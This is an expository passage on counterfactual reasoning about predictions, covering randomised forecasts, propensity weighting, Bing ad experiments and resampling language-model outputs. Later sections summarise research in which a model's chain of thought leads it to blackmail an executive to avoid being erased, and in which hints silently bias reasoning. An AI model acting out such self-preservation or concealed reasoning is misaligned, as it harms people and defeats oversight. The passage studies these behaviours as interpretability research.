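In one case, the program is more complex than the relationship it describes, as modern machine learning models often are. Suppose that the program publishes *q* = 2*x* + *x*² and that the analyst knows the outcome depends linearly on *x* and *q*. If the true rule is again *y* = *x* + 0.5*q*, the outcomes follow 2*x* + 0.5*x*². The *x*² term must have come through the prediction, because the direct influence of *x* is linear. Its coefficient is half the one in *q*, so the effect of the prediction is 0.5. In the census data, the researchers used a neural network with three hidden units to model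 the direct influence of the features. Recording the predictions began to help once the predicting network was more complex than that.

The weakness is the assumption that the features' direct influence is linear. If that influence also has a bend, the analyst will mistakenly attribute the bend to the prediction, and the data won't show the error.

In the other case, the program publishes one of a few categories. Suppose it publishes 0 whenever *x* is below 5 and 4 otherwise. Under the same rule for outcomes, the outcome is about 5 for a case just below the threshold and about 7 for a case just above it. The two cases are nearly identical except for the forecast, so the jump of 2 is the effect of raising the forecast by 4. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. A bank could apply it to borrowers just above and just below the cut-off for a higher interest rate. But the comparison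 covers only people near the cut-off, and extending it to everyone else requires assuming that the prediction adds the same amount whatever the person's features.

In the census experiment, adding squares and products of the features to the predictor worked as well as adding noise, and so did rounding its predictions to four values. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues still recommend changing a predictor in small steps, because conclusions about a very different predictor depend more on the assumptions.

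Some systems also contain usable randomness that nobody added on purpose. A school-leaver's test score measures ability imperfectly, so two equally able students can receive different predictions of their college results. If analysts know enough about the errors in the test, they can use that difference to find the effect of the prediction. Where a prediction matters only through a later yes-or-no decision, randomising the decision is also enough.

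### Weighting each case by its probability

Adding the same noise to every forecast is easy to analyse, but a system may instead choose between a few answers with probabilities that depend on the case. Suppose it publishes a high or low forecast for each of 200 companies. Half are strong and have an 80 per cent chance of getting the high forecast, while the other half are weak and have a 20 per cent chance. A high forecast adds 2 to any company's profit.

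| Companies | Forecast | Number | Profit of each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | High | 80 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Strong | Low | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| Weak | High | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Weak | Low | 80 | 2 | 1.25 |

Companies with a high forecast earn 8.8 on average and companies with a low one earn 3.2. The gap of 5.6 is nearly three times the real effect, because most of the companies with high forecasts were already strong.

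Inverse propensity weighting corrects this by giving each case a weight of one divided by its propensity, the probability that it had of receiving the answer it received. A weak company with a high forecast had a probability of 0.2, so it counts five times, representing itself and four weak companies that got the low forecast. The weighted profits of companies with high forecasts total 80 × 1.25 × 10 + 20 × 5 × 4 = 1,400. Divided by 200 companies, that is 7, which is what the average company would earn if every company got a high forecast. The same calculation for low forecasts gives 5, and the difference is the true effect of 2.

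An analyst can also use the same records to estimate the results of a policy that nobody tried. Each case is weighted by the probability of its answer under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy gave every company a high forecast half the time, a strong company with a high forecast would get a weight of 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

The weights are accurate only if the probabilities are. Owners who use their own random device know these exactly, but an observer of other people's choices has to estimate them. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the danger with a medical study of kidney stones. A less invasive treatment succeeded in 83 per cent of patients, against 78 per cent for open surgery. Yet surgery did better for both small stones (93 per cent against 87) and large ones (73 against 69). The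 less invasive treatment looked better overall because doctors had mostly chosen it for small stones, which are easier to treat. An analyst can correct for stone size because it was recorded, but not for reasons that nobody wrote down. Choosing at random avoids this problem because the choice doesn't depend on any such reasons.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem, which is that the estimate can depend on very few cases. If weak companies had a 1 per cent chance of a high forecast, perhaps only one would get it. That company would have a weight of 100, and the whole estimate would depend on its luck. Bottou and colleagues discard cases whose weights exceed a limit, which they set at the fifth-largest weight in the data. They then calculate how much the discarded cases could matter. If every outcome lies between 0 and some maximum, the missing part is at most that maximum times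 the probability that the new policy would produce a case with a weight above the limit.

This gives them two separate measures of uncertainty. If the sample is too small, they can keep collecting data in the same way. But that will help little if the uncertainty comes from answers the system almost never gives, and in that case they need to randomise more widely.

### Randomising 22 million search pages

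Bottou and colleagues applied this weighting to advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. An advertisement can appear above the search results or in a less prominent sidebar. It appears above the results only if its score exceeds a minimum called the reserve. The score is based on the advertiser's bid and a predicted probability of a click. Lowering the reserves puts more advertisements above the results, but too many irrelevant ones annoy users. The team wanted to know what would have happened with other reserves. They randomised the reserves rather than the click predictions, but the statistical reasoning is the same.

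For five weeks the engine multiplied the reserves on each page in the experiment by a random number. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95 per cent of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. The team reweighted data from 22 million result pages to estimate the effect of many alternative settings. Suppose we want to know what would have happened if reserves had been 18 per cent lower on average, with the same spread. A page that got a multiplier of 0.8 receives a weight of about 1.19, because such multipliers would have been more common. A page with a multiplier of 1.5 receives a weight of about 0.30.

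The team tested the estimates by running a second, equally large group of pages with reserves about 18 per cent lower. The number of prominent advertisements, the clicks and the revenue per page all matched the estimates closely. This is much stronger evidence than the census experiment offers, because real users decided what to click. But the change was modest and well inside the range that the team had randomised, and the uncertainty rose sharply outside that range.

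A third group of pages ran without any randomisation, so the team could measure its effect. Randomising the reserves caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of prominent advertisements. Clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. An ordinary experiment would have required the team to build each proposed change fully and would typically have taken a couple of months, whereas one set of randomised data can answer many questions, such as what would happen if the reserves depended on the search. A search for "car insurance", for instance, attracts more advertisers than one for "common cause principle".

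### Three assumptions behind the estimates

All these methods assume that the outcome depends on the published value and not on how the system produced it. A 9 produced by noise must affect investors the same way as a 9 computed from the accounts. The assumption fails if investors can tell the two apart, or if they respond to the rule that generates the forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also assume that predictions do not change the features, so companies do not rewrite their accounts to get a better forecast.

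Another assumption is that one case's answer does not affect another case's outcome. Suppose a person's outcome rises by 0.5 for each extra unit in her own forecast and by 0.2 for each extra unit in her neighbours' average forecast. Changing her forecast alone has an effect of 0.5 per unit, but a new program that raises everyone's forecast has an effect of 0.7 per unit. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the ordinary learning method can find the full 0.7 if neighbours are alike and so receive the same predictions. Adding separate noise to each person's forecast makes neighbours' predictions less alike, so randomising this way tends to recover the smaller effect.

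Bottou and colleagues met a similar difficulty with reactions over time. They assigned pages to the experiment regardless of who was searching, and asked what would have happened without any reaction from users or advertisers. Their estimates therefore miss the effect of people learning to ignore advertisements after seeing too many. To watch for such effects, they recommend also tracking measures such as human ratings of advertisement relevance.

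The result is also always an average. Company 20 has one profit each year, under whichever forecast the owners published, and nobody sees what it would have been under the other. Suppose that publishing 9 instead of 6 raises profits by 1.8 on average among similar companies. Every company might gain 1.8, or half might gain 3.6 and the rest nothing. More detailed features narrow the group over which the analyst averages, but they never provide the same company in the same year with both forecasts. Bottou and colleagues choose averages deliberately, because a randomised experiment can measure them and they avoid the difficulties of interpreting claims about what would have happened in one particular case.

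### The price of a random answer

Noise that does almost no harm on a search page can do serious harm elsewhere. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a lender whose credit predictions determine interest rates. If the lender randomises its predictions to learn how rates affect repayment, it also randomises the rates. Some applicants will pay more than their records justify, and some of those may default as a result. The researchers note that regulation currently prevents lenders from doing this, and they also mention harm to third parties, the welfare of users, and businesses' interest in keeping their predictions valuable to customers. Hospitals that withhold risk scores from randomly chosen patients face a similar objection.

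Designers can reduce the harm from randomising by adding less noise, but they then need more data and learn about a narrower range of answers. They can also exclude some answers. Bottou and colleagues say that certain ways of placing advertisements are not worth exploring because people know that they encourage fraud. The experiment then contains no evidence about those answers, so their method can only put bounds on their effects. A lender that never offers reckless loans likewise learns nothing directly about how they would turn out, though it may accept that.

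### Learning the effect in advance

Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI predictor that would learn about the effects of its answers before it publishes any that matter. It must be able to answer questions that include a clause of the form "do(published answer = *q*)", which may change its estimates of later events but not of earlier ones. If somebody sets the forecast for company 20 to 9, the predictor should predict a higher profit and leave its estimates of the existing accounts unchanged. It would thus separate the effects of publishing a 9 from the evidence that computing a 9 provides.

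The training data would include statements about such interventions, which the designers could generate from causal models. Bengio and colleagues also suggest creating toy situations in which a published prediction changes the outcome, and adding the results to the data. As with the earlier results about overlap, if the published answer in each toy case were a fixed function of the facts, its effect could not be identified from the data. The answers therefore need to vary for reasons unrelated to those facts, and in toy cases the resulting mistakes do little harm.

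The drawback is that the predictor has to apply what it learns to the cases that matter. Bengio and colleagues assume that every future event follows a causal mechanism that also operated somewhere in the past. That is reasonable for physics, but investors with their own money at stake may not behave like participants in a toy market. The paper argues for a design but reports no experiment that tests whether the learning transfers.

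Before the system releases an answer, separate code checks that it would remain the prediction after its own effect. In symbols, the released value *q* should satisfy

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(published answer = *q*)),

where *Q* is the predictor's estimate. For company 20, only 10.5 passes. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, studied the same condition in the 1950s. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, they showed that a suitable value always exists if outcomes lie in a fixed range and change continuously with the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, a continuous line from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to cross the diagonal, where the two are equal.

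If the outcome's probability jumps as the forecast changes, there may be no crossing, as in the Covid-19 example, where every forecast makes itself wrong. Bengio and colleagues would then have the code release the value with the smallest mismatch. In that example the value is exactly one half, which is just too low to make the government act. The outbreak is therefore certain, and the forecast is wrong by 50 percentage points.

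There may also be many suitable values. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that moves one step right or left at each moment. The probability of a step to the right equals the published probability, except that it never falls below one quarter or rises above three quarters. Every forecast within those limits makes itself true. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 by publishing three quarters whenever the number was below 10 and one quarter whenever it was above. The consistency check would not catch this, because every forecast would be perfectly accurate.

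The protection has to come from the training. In this example left and right are mirror images, and Bengio and colleagues argue that training which ignores the consequences of publication contains nothing that would favour one over the other. A predictor that respects the symmetry must match any pull towards 10 on one side with an equal pull towards −10 on the other, so it cannot steer the number to 10 from everywhere. It could still steer the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their formal version of the training requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's answers.

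## What do repeated samples from a language model show?

The owners of the profit forecaster had to add noise to their program's answers, but a language model's answers are usually random already. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token. The model then computes new scores from the longer text. Two runs can therefore diverge at any token, which lets researchers study what a model would have answered if it had written something else along the way.

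### Temperature

The temperature, T, sets how the software turns scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose a model has written "Next year the profit of company 20 will", and only three tokens can follow: "rise" with a score of 2, "hold" with a score of 1 and "fall" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "rise" has a probability of 7.39/11.11 = 0.665.

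| Temperature | "rise" | "hold" | "fall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling every score, which widens the gaps between them. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, makes the model a deterministic predictor again.

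Many systems also discard unlikely tokens. With the top-p setting at 0.95, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95 and draws only from those. At a temperature of 1 it would keep all three tokens in the example, because the first two add up to 0.910. At 0.7 the first two add up to 0.956, so the model would never write "fall".

Temperature also affects the distributions of later tokens. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely a distribution spreads, in units called nats. The three tokens have an entropy of 0.83 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.44 at 0.5 and zero in the limit of zero temperature. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had Llama-3.1-70B continue 20 web texts at each of several temperatures. At a temperature of 1 the entropy stayed roughly level throughout the text, but at lower temperatures it fell as the text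 grew longer. They attribute this to low temperatures producing runs of unsurprising tokens, which make the model more certain about the next one. A researcher who samples at 0.7 therefore cannot work out the model's behaviour at 1 by rescaling the frequencies of its final answers.

### Resampling from a chosen point

A researcher can find out what the model would have forecast if it had written "fall" by keeping the text up to that point, adding "fall", and having the model finish the text many times. Suppose 5 per cent of these continuations end with a forecast of 9, compared with 30 per cent after "hold" and 80 per cent after "rise". At a temperature of 1, the model writes "rise", "hold" and "fall" with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the overall probability of 9 from this point is 0.665 × 0.80 + 0.245 × 0.30 + 0.090 × 0.05 = 0.61. Writing "rise" raises it to 0.80, and writing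 "fall" lowers it to 0.05.

The conditional frequency is well defined because "fall" has a positive probability. It also avoids the confounding that affected records of published forecasts, where a high forecast was partly a sign of a healthy company. The model computes its next scores from the text alone, so a "fall" that it drew leads to the same probabilities as a "fall" that somebody typed if the rest of the text is the same, apart from tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic.

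These frequencies describe the distribution of continuations, not any particular run. Suppose the model wrote "rise" in one run and ended with 9. We can't infer from the 5 per cent figure whether that run would still have ended with 9 if the model had written "fall", because each continuation makes new random draws. We would need a rule for which of the original draws to reuse. The frequencies are also estimates. A frequency near one half has a standard error of 5 percentage points with 100 continuations and about 9 with 30.

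### Single tokens that change the answer

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) applied this method at every token of a response. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, wrote one response to each of 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At every position in a response, the researchers took the ten most likely tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5 per cent, and collected 30 continuations for each. A second model extracted the final answers. A forking token is one whose replacement with another token leads to a very different set of answers.

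One question depended on identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common in the continuations until token 34. There the model wrote "Mia", and almost all later continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. A researcher who looked only at the end of the response would have estimated the model's confidence at nearly 100 per cent, but at the first token it was about 40 per cent. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 but gave the result as 9.8. At that point "9" had a probability of 54 per cent and "8" had 29 per cent. Some forks were harder to explain. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket to add an unnecessary detail.

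Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model that detects sudden changes in a series. It found at least one change in 63 per cent of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43 per cent of responses to exam questions on many subjects, and between 27 and 32 per cent of responses to two sets of mathematical problems and to questions like the one about the actress. It found changes in 7 per cent of short stories and in none of the responses to a simple coin-flipping puzzle.

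Unlikely tokens can matter collectively. If every token in a 100-token response has a 2 per cent chance of diverting it, only 13 per cent of responses will finish without a diversion. Bigelow and colleagues estimate that the average chance of finishing without a large shift is between 13 and 33 per cent, depending on the task. A large shift is something like a change from an even split between two answers to a split of 92 to 8. The experiment needed about a million tokens per question, so the samples are small, and newer models may behave differently.

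A later paper, *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), gives three examples from a small Llama model that used greedy decoding on school mathematics problems. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its count. When the researchers weakened an internal signal that favours common words, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the correct answer. The unmodified model had already ranked "invited" second or third, but repeated greedy decoding would never have revealed this. The researchers describe the three cases as illustrations only.

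### Sentences in a chain of thought

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled these chains sentence by sentence, using a version of DeepSeek's R1 model at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences. To test a sentence, they compared the final answers of 100 continuations that started just after it with those of 100 that started just before it.

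They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), where p(a) is the frequency of answer a without the sentence and q(a) is its frequency with it. If half the answers are correct without the sentence, the divergence is 0.51 when 90 per cent are correct with it and 0.02 when 60 per cent are. A continuation that begins by restating the removed sentence is little evidence of what happens without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore count only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the removed one, according to an automatic similarity measure. They call the result counterfactual importance.

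In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 20, but the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the answer is 19. The model's reasoning first headed towards 20, and the share of continuations with the correct answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, the model began to convert the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply.

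Earlier researchers often interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. That method ranks calculations highest and misses the importance of the thirteenth sentence, because the model has not yet done the calculation that sentence leads to. Resampling gives the highest scores to sentences that state a plan or express doubt about an earlier step, since much of the calculation follows once the model has chosen a plan.

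A removed idea can also come back later in the same response. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (*Thought Branches*, 2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea did not return, and counted the attempts this took. They studied a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that a company executive is about to erase it and is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence at a temperature of 0.7.

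Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. The divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003, equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in an evenly split choice between two options. Sentences that formed a plan had much more influence. Macar and colleagues take this as evidence, though not definitive evidence, that the statements about survival did not drive the blackmail, because a model's internal processing may not match the text it writes.

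In another experiment, a model decided whether to interview a job candidate. When it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided against an interview 99 per cent of the time. Yet the sentence's measured effect was tiny, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Counting which sentences accompany which answers would have made this sentence look decisive.

They also used resampling to find where a hint influenced a chain of thought that never mentioned it. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong, and selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two sentences, and so on, into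 a prompt with no hint, and ran 100 continuations each time. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as they copied more sentences. The hint seems to have biased many small steps instead of adding a single obviously false step.

A sentence with a low score may still have contributed to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the example of a strong model that evaluates a logical expression and reaches the right answer whichever step the researchers resample from, but might fail if it could write no steps at all. Similarly, *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that after researchers edited or deleted one important step, the model could still recover the correct answer from the others.

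### Text the model sampled and text somebody inserted

Resampling produces only alternatives that the model happens to write. Many researchers instead insert or edit text to put the model in a situation of their choosing. A prefill is text they write as the start of the model's reply. As explained above, identical text has the same effect whoever wrote it, but researchers rarely insert the text that the model would have written.

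Macar and colleagues compared the two methods in the blackmail scenario and in a similar one where the assistant could expose the executive's conduct. They inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. Some were handwritten, some came from another model, and some came from the same model in a different context. For the fourth type, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model at the point of insertion and picked one with the desired meaning. An automatic judge then classified what happened immediately afterwards. The table gives the percentage of insertions that had no effect and the percentage that changed the model's plan. The model responded to the remaining insertions but kept its plan.

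| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: new plan | Exposure: no effect | Exposure: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 |
| Same model, different context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 |
| Sampled at that point | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored sampled sentences less than half as often as inserted ones, although the share of new plans rose by only three to five points. The difference in final behaviour was larger. Inserted sentences mostly left the rate of blackmail almost unchanged, whereas some sampled ones eliminated it. The likely reason is that sampled sentences fit what comes before them, while models tend to ignore or correct those that don't. Since the sentences also differed in wording, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes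 from fit and how much from content. The results suggest that handwritten edits can make a chain of thought look less influential than it is.

G. and Lindsey found a difference even when the inserted text was the model's own. They asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to describe haggis and kept the opening words of its reply, "Haggis is". They then placed those words at the start of its reply to a different request, to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The text that followed had higher entropy than when the same words followed the request about haggis. This happened in all eight subject areas they tried. The base model, which lacks the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed the opposite pattern. In a separate comparison of five assistant models, each had lower entropy on its own text than on text from any of the others.

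Part of the explanation is that unexpected tokens make a model less certain about what comes next. When G. and Lindsey artificially strengthened the model's internal representation of surprise, its entropy rose. They conclude that a model behaves differently after a prefill than it does naturally, which makes prefills less reliable for testing and training. They used simple prompts and models well behind the most capable ones.

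In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked newer models whether a reply was their own. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions about preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games, and kept those a model answered consistently across seven phrasings. They then inserted text that supported the opposite choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of these insertions, depending on where the text appeared, and never flagged an untampered reply. With the most helpful prompting, it flagged 95 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning.

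Models often returned to their usual choice without flagging the insertion. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in 25 per cent of cases when the insertions were in its reasoning. Across all the models, the correlation between detecting an insertion and returning to the usual choice was only 0.08. Models were far more likely to depart from inserted text when it contradicted their usual choice than when it supported it. They may therefore return because their usual preference is strong, without recognising that somebody else wrote the text.

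Some of the apparent recognition came from formatting errors. In one test, the software had left hidden tags in the inserted messages, Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence, and removing them changed the results. When the researchers only asked models to continue a tampered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the tampering. Still, an evaluation that uses a prefill to test whether a model will continue misbehaving may understate the risk, because the model may behave better in a conversation it treats as foreign. In one such evaluation, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88 per cent of the inserted conversations. Wang and colleagues had no genuine examples of similar misconduct, so they could not tell how often it would disown those too.

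### Asking the model what would have changed its answer

Researchers can use less computation by asking the model itself. In most studies of this approach, they ask what change to the question would have led to a different answer. Unlike a self-counterfactual, this involves no contradiction even for a deterministic predictor, because anyone can run the program on the changed question and check whether its answer changes.

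*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes the usual test. A model classifies a film review as negative, for example, and then rewrites it into a version it would classify as positive. The researchers submit the rewritten review in a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the new one. The paper concludes that explanations of this kind are unreliable. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models proposed edits that changed their own answers more often. Prompting a model to start from a rationale produced smaller edits that were closer to the reasons people gave, but these changed the model's answers less often. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the model would behave as described.

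Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested similar claims about behaviour that arose in ordinary use. Google's Gemma-3-27B was explaining code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had caused the mistake.

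An automated investigator collected thousands of examples like this one. The researchers turned each into yes-or-no questions about whether a certain edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as a real cause if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no real effect if the change was at most 15. With 30 responses with the edit and 30 without, the standard error of the difference can reach 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be chance. Leaving out edits with changes between 15 and 50 points avoids most mislabelling.

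Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to answer these questions about themselves. The trained models did substantially better, including on prompts from a different source and on questions about hints like the professor's. Training them to give open-ended explanations had mixed results. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the effect of an edit has little use in itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and sample again. The predictions are useful for measuring whether the training works.

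Other studies test whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations helped both people and other language models predict answers to altered questions, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds this test into the prompt, which tells the model that a simulator will read its reasoning and try to predict its answer to a changed question, so the reasoning should mention everything that matters.

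### Rare answers and published answers

Resampling works best on questions where the model's answers already vary. Bogdan and colleagues picked problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For the job interviews, Macar and colleagues picked a model and eight prompts with mixed decisions, and they note that their method "hinges on variability". An answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 100 runs, and an answer that never appears in those runs could still have a probability as high as about 3 per cent. An alternative token has no chance of appearing if it falls below the 5 per cent cut-off in the experiment with forking tokens, or outside the top-p limit.

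Assistant training can make a model's answers less varied. G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1 to each of eight open requests, such as a request to think of a food. For every request, the assistant version of Llama chose fewer different topics than the version without assistant training. A researcher can raise the temperature to get more variety, but that changes the distribution under study. The researcher can also type in the rare answer, but this has the drawbacks of a prefill.

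Private samples cannot show how an alternative answer would affect the world, even if it appears often, because nobody has acted on it. Suppose a language model forecasts a profit of 6 for company 20 in 80 of 100 runs and 9 in the other 20. To learn how forecasts affect profits, the model's owners would still have to publish one randomly drawn forecast for each of many companies and record the profits.

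The model's own sampling could then replace the noise that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues added, since the draw depends on nothing about the company beyond what is in the prompt. The private runs would still be useful for weighting the results. Many chains of thought can end in 9, so no single token probability gives the chance of that answer. But 9 came up in 20 of the 100 runs, which gives an estimated probability of about 0.2. A published 9 would therefore get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The standard error of the estimated probability is 4 percentage points, so the right weight could easily be as low as about 4 or as high as about 6.

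## Is the random seed not a fixed fact too?

Suppose the owners of the profit forecaster replace their fixed program with one that draws its answer at random. For company 20, it returns 6 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2, and this year it returns 6. The owners hope this makes "what if it had returned 9?" an ordinary question about chance. But the seed is one more input that helps fix the answer, so a sceptic can object that "it could have answered otherwise" is as false of this run as it was of the old program.

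Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, express both sides of this in a pair of formulas for language models. Let *S* be the text and other information that the model works from, P the model's probabilities and D the procedure that picks the tokens. Before anybody sets the state of the random number generator, the output *Y* is a sample,

*Y* ~ D(P(· | *S*)).

If *R* is the state of the generator, and the model, the text, the procedure and the hardware's arithmetic all stay the same, the output is an ordinary function of its inputs:

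*Y* = D(P(· | *S*), *R*).

They compare this to a computer simulation, which people describe with probabilities even though anyone with the seed can reproduce a run exactly. The sceptic argues that every actual run has some *R*, so the second formula applies to it.

### Where the draws come from

The strength of the objection depends on the source of the randomness. Most software uses a pseudorandom generator. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7 it computes 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 6, and dividing that remainder by 16 gives a draw of 0.375. The forecaster returns 6 for any draw below 0.8, so it returns 6. It would have needed a remainder of at least 13 to return 9. But supposing that seed 7 gives 13 means supposing that 38 leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 16. Given the seed, each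 draw is a theorem of arithmetic, so supposing that it was different is a counterpossible.

Often the seed could have been different, for instance because the program reads it from the computer's clock. Seed 2 gives 13, so the forecaster would have returned 9 with that seed. However, changing the seed also changes the later draws. Seed 7 gives 6, 1 and 8, while seed 2 gives 13, 4 and 7. If the owners use these draws for three companies, they may want to suppose that only the first draw was different, giving 13, 1 and 8. No seed produces that sequence, because this generator always gives 4 after 13. Generators in real use have far more possible states, but a 32-bit seed still selects one of only about 4.3 billion sequences. And if a programmer typed the seed into the code, supposing a different seed means supposing a different program.

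A coin or the electrical noise in a circuit is a physical source of randomness. According to classical physics, the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later, so how the coin lands follows from the push of the thumb, the spin and the air. Supposing that it landed the other way therefore contradicts the past and the laws taken together, but not logic or arithmetic, so it is not a counterpossible in the strict sense.

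Some hardware generators use quantum events, such as whether a single photon passes through a half-silvered mirror or bounces off it. On the textbook account, nothing earlier determines which happens. Bohmian mechanics, a rival account, gives every particle a definite position at all times, and the starting positions determine the result. On the many-worlds account, both results occur in separate branches of a universe that evolves deterministically. So whether the photon could have gone the other way depends on the interpretation, and experiments have not settled which one is right. Using a quantum generator therefore does not prove that a program could have answered otherwise.

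### Counterfactuals in a deterministic world

If determinism made it senseless to ask what would have happened, everyday questions about matches and missed trains would be senseless too. On Lewis's influential 1979 account, when we suppose that the coin landed heads, the closest possible world has exactly the same history as ours until shortly before the toss. Then a small event, perhaps a few extra nerve signals in the thumb, breaks our laws of nature, and afterwards the laws hold again. Lewis called such an event a small miracle. The accounts and the investors stay exactly as they were before the toss, which is what the owners need.

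Many philosophers dislike the idea that our laws would have been false had the coin landed heads. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that we should keep the laws and let the past be slightly different instead. The differences would go all the way back, but they could be microscopic and affect nothing people care about until the toss. The drawback is that if a coin had landed heads this morning, the state of the universe billions of years ago would have been different. Defenders of Lewis think this is worse than a miracle. The dispute makes no practical difference to the owners, because both views change the coin and keep the accounts and the investors the same in every respect that matters to the owners.

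A related dispute is about what a person could have done, rather than what would have happened. Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, our actions are not up to us, because they follow from the distant past and the laws of nature, which are not up to us either. Lewis replied that a person could have done something that would have required a small miracle beforehand, which is a much weaker claim than that she could have broken a law of nature. The owners do not have to take a side, because they are asking what investors would have done with a 9, not whether the program was free.

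Real chance can even make counterfactuals harder to assess. If nothing determines how a coin lands, then "if I had tossed it, it would have landed heads" seems false, and so does the same sentence with tails. We can say only that it might have landed either way. Alan Hájek argues that most everyday counterfactuals are false for this sort of reason, because there is usually a tiny chance that things would have gone differently. Likewise, if a program makes thousands of truly random draws after the point of interest, there may be no single thing that it would have written.

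These accounts may be able to make sense of a question about a pseudorandom draw. No physical miracle could make 38 leave a remainder of 13, but something could have changed the 6 in the computer's memory to a 13. The computer would then have printed 9, and investors would have read it, though the computer would have been executing its program wrongly. This resembles Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic ray example, in which an agent took the best action only if its circuits were damaged. The reply to the sceptic depends on why this kind of damage is harmless.

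### What a different draw leaves alone

The draw is not computed from anything the predictor knows or works out about the company. In the old program, a 9 could come only from different accounts or from different reasoning about them. The new program computes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 from the accounts, then compares 0.8 with the draw. If we suppose the draw was 0.8125 instead of 0.375, the answer changes, but the accounts, the reasoning and the probabilities stay the same.

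The reply doesn't refute the sceptic's logic. If we count the generator as part of the program and keep its arithmetic, supposing a different draw is still contradictory, so it proves everything. The reply instead draws a boundary around the forecaster and treats the draw as an outside input. This is standard in causal models, where such inputs are called exogenous. The boundary is much easier to defend here than in the old program, where the owners would have had to place it inside the reasoning itself. But the probabilities are inside the boundary, so asking what would happen if they were 0.5 and 0.5 means asking about a different program.

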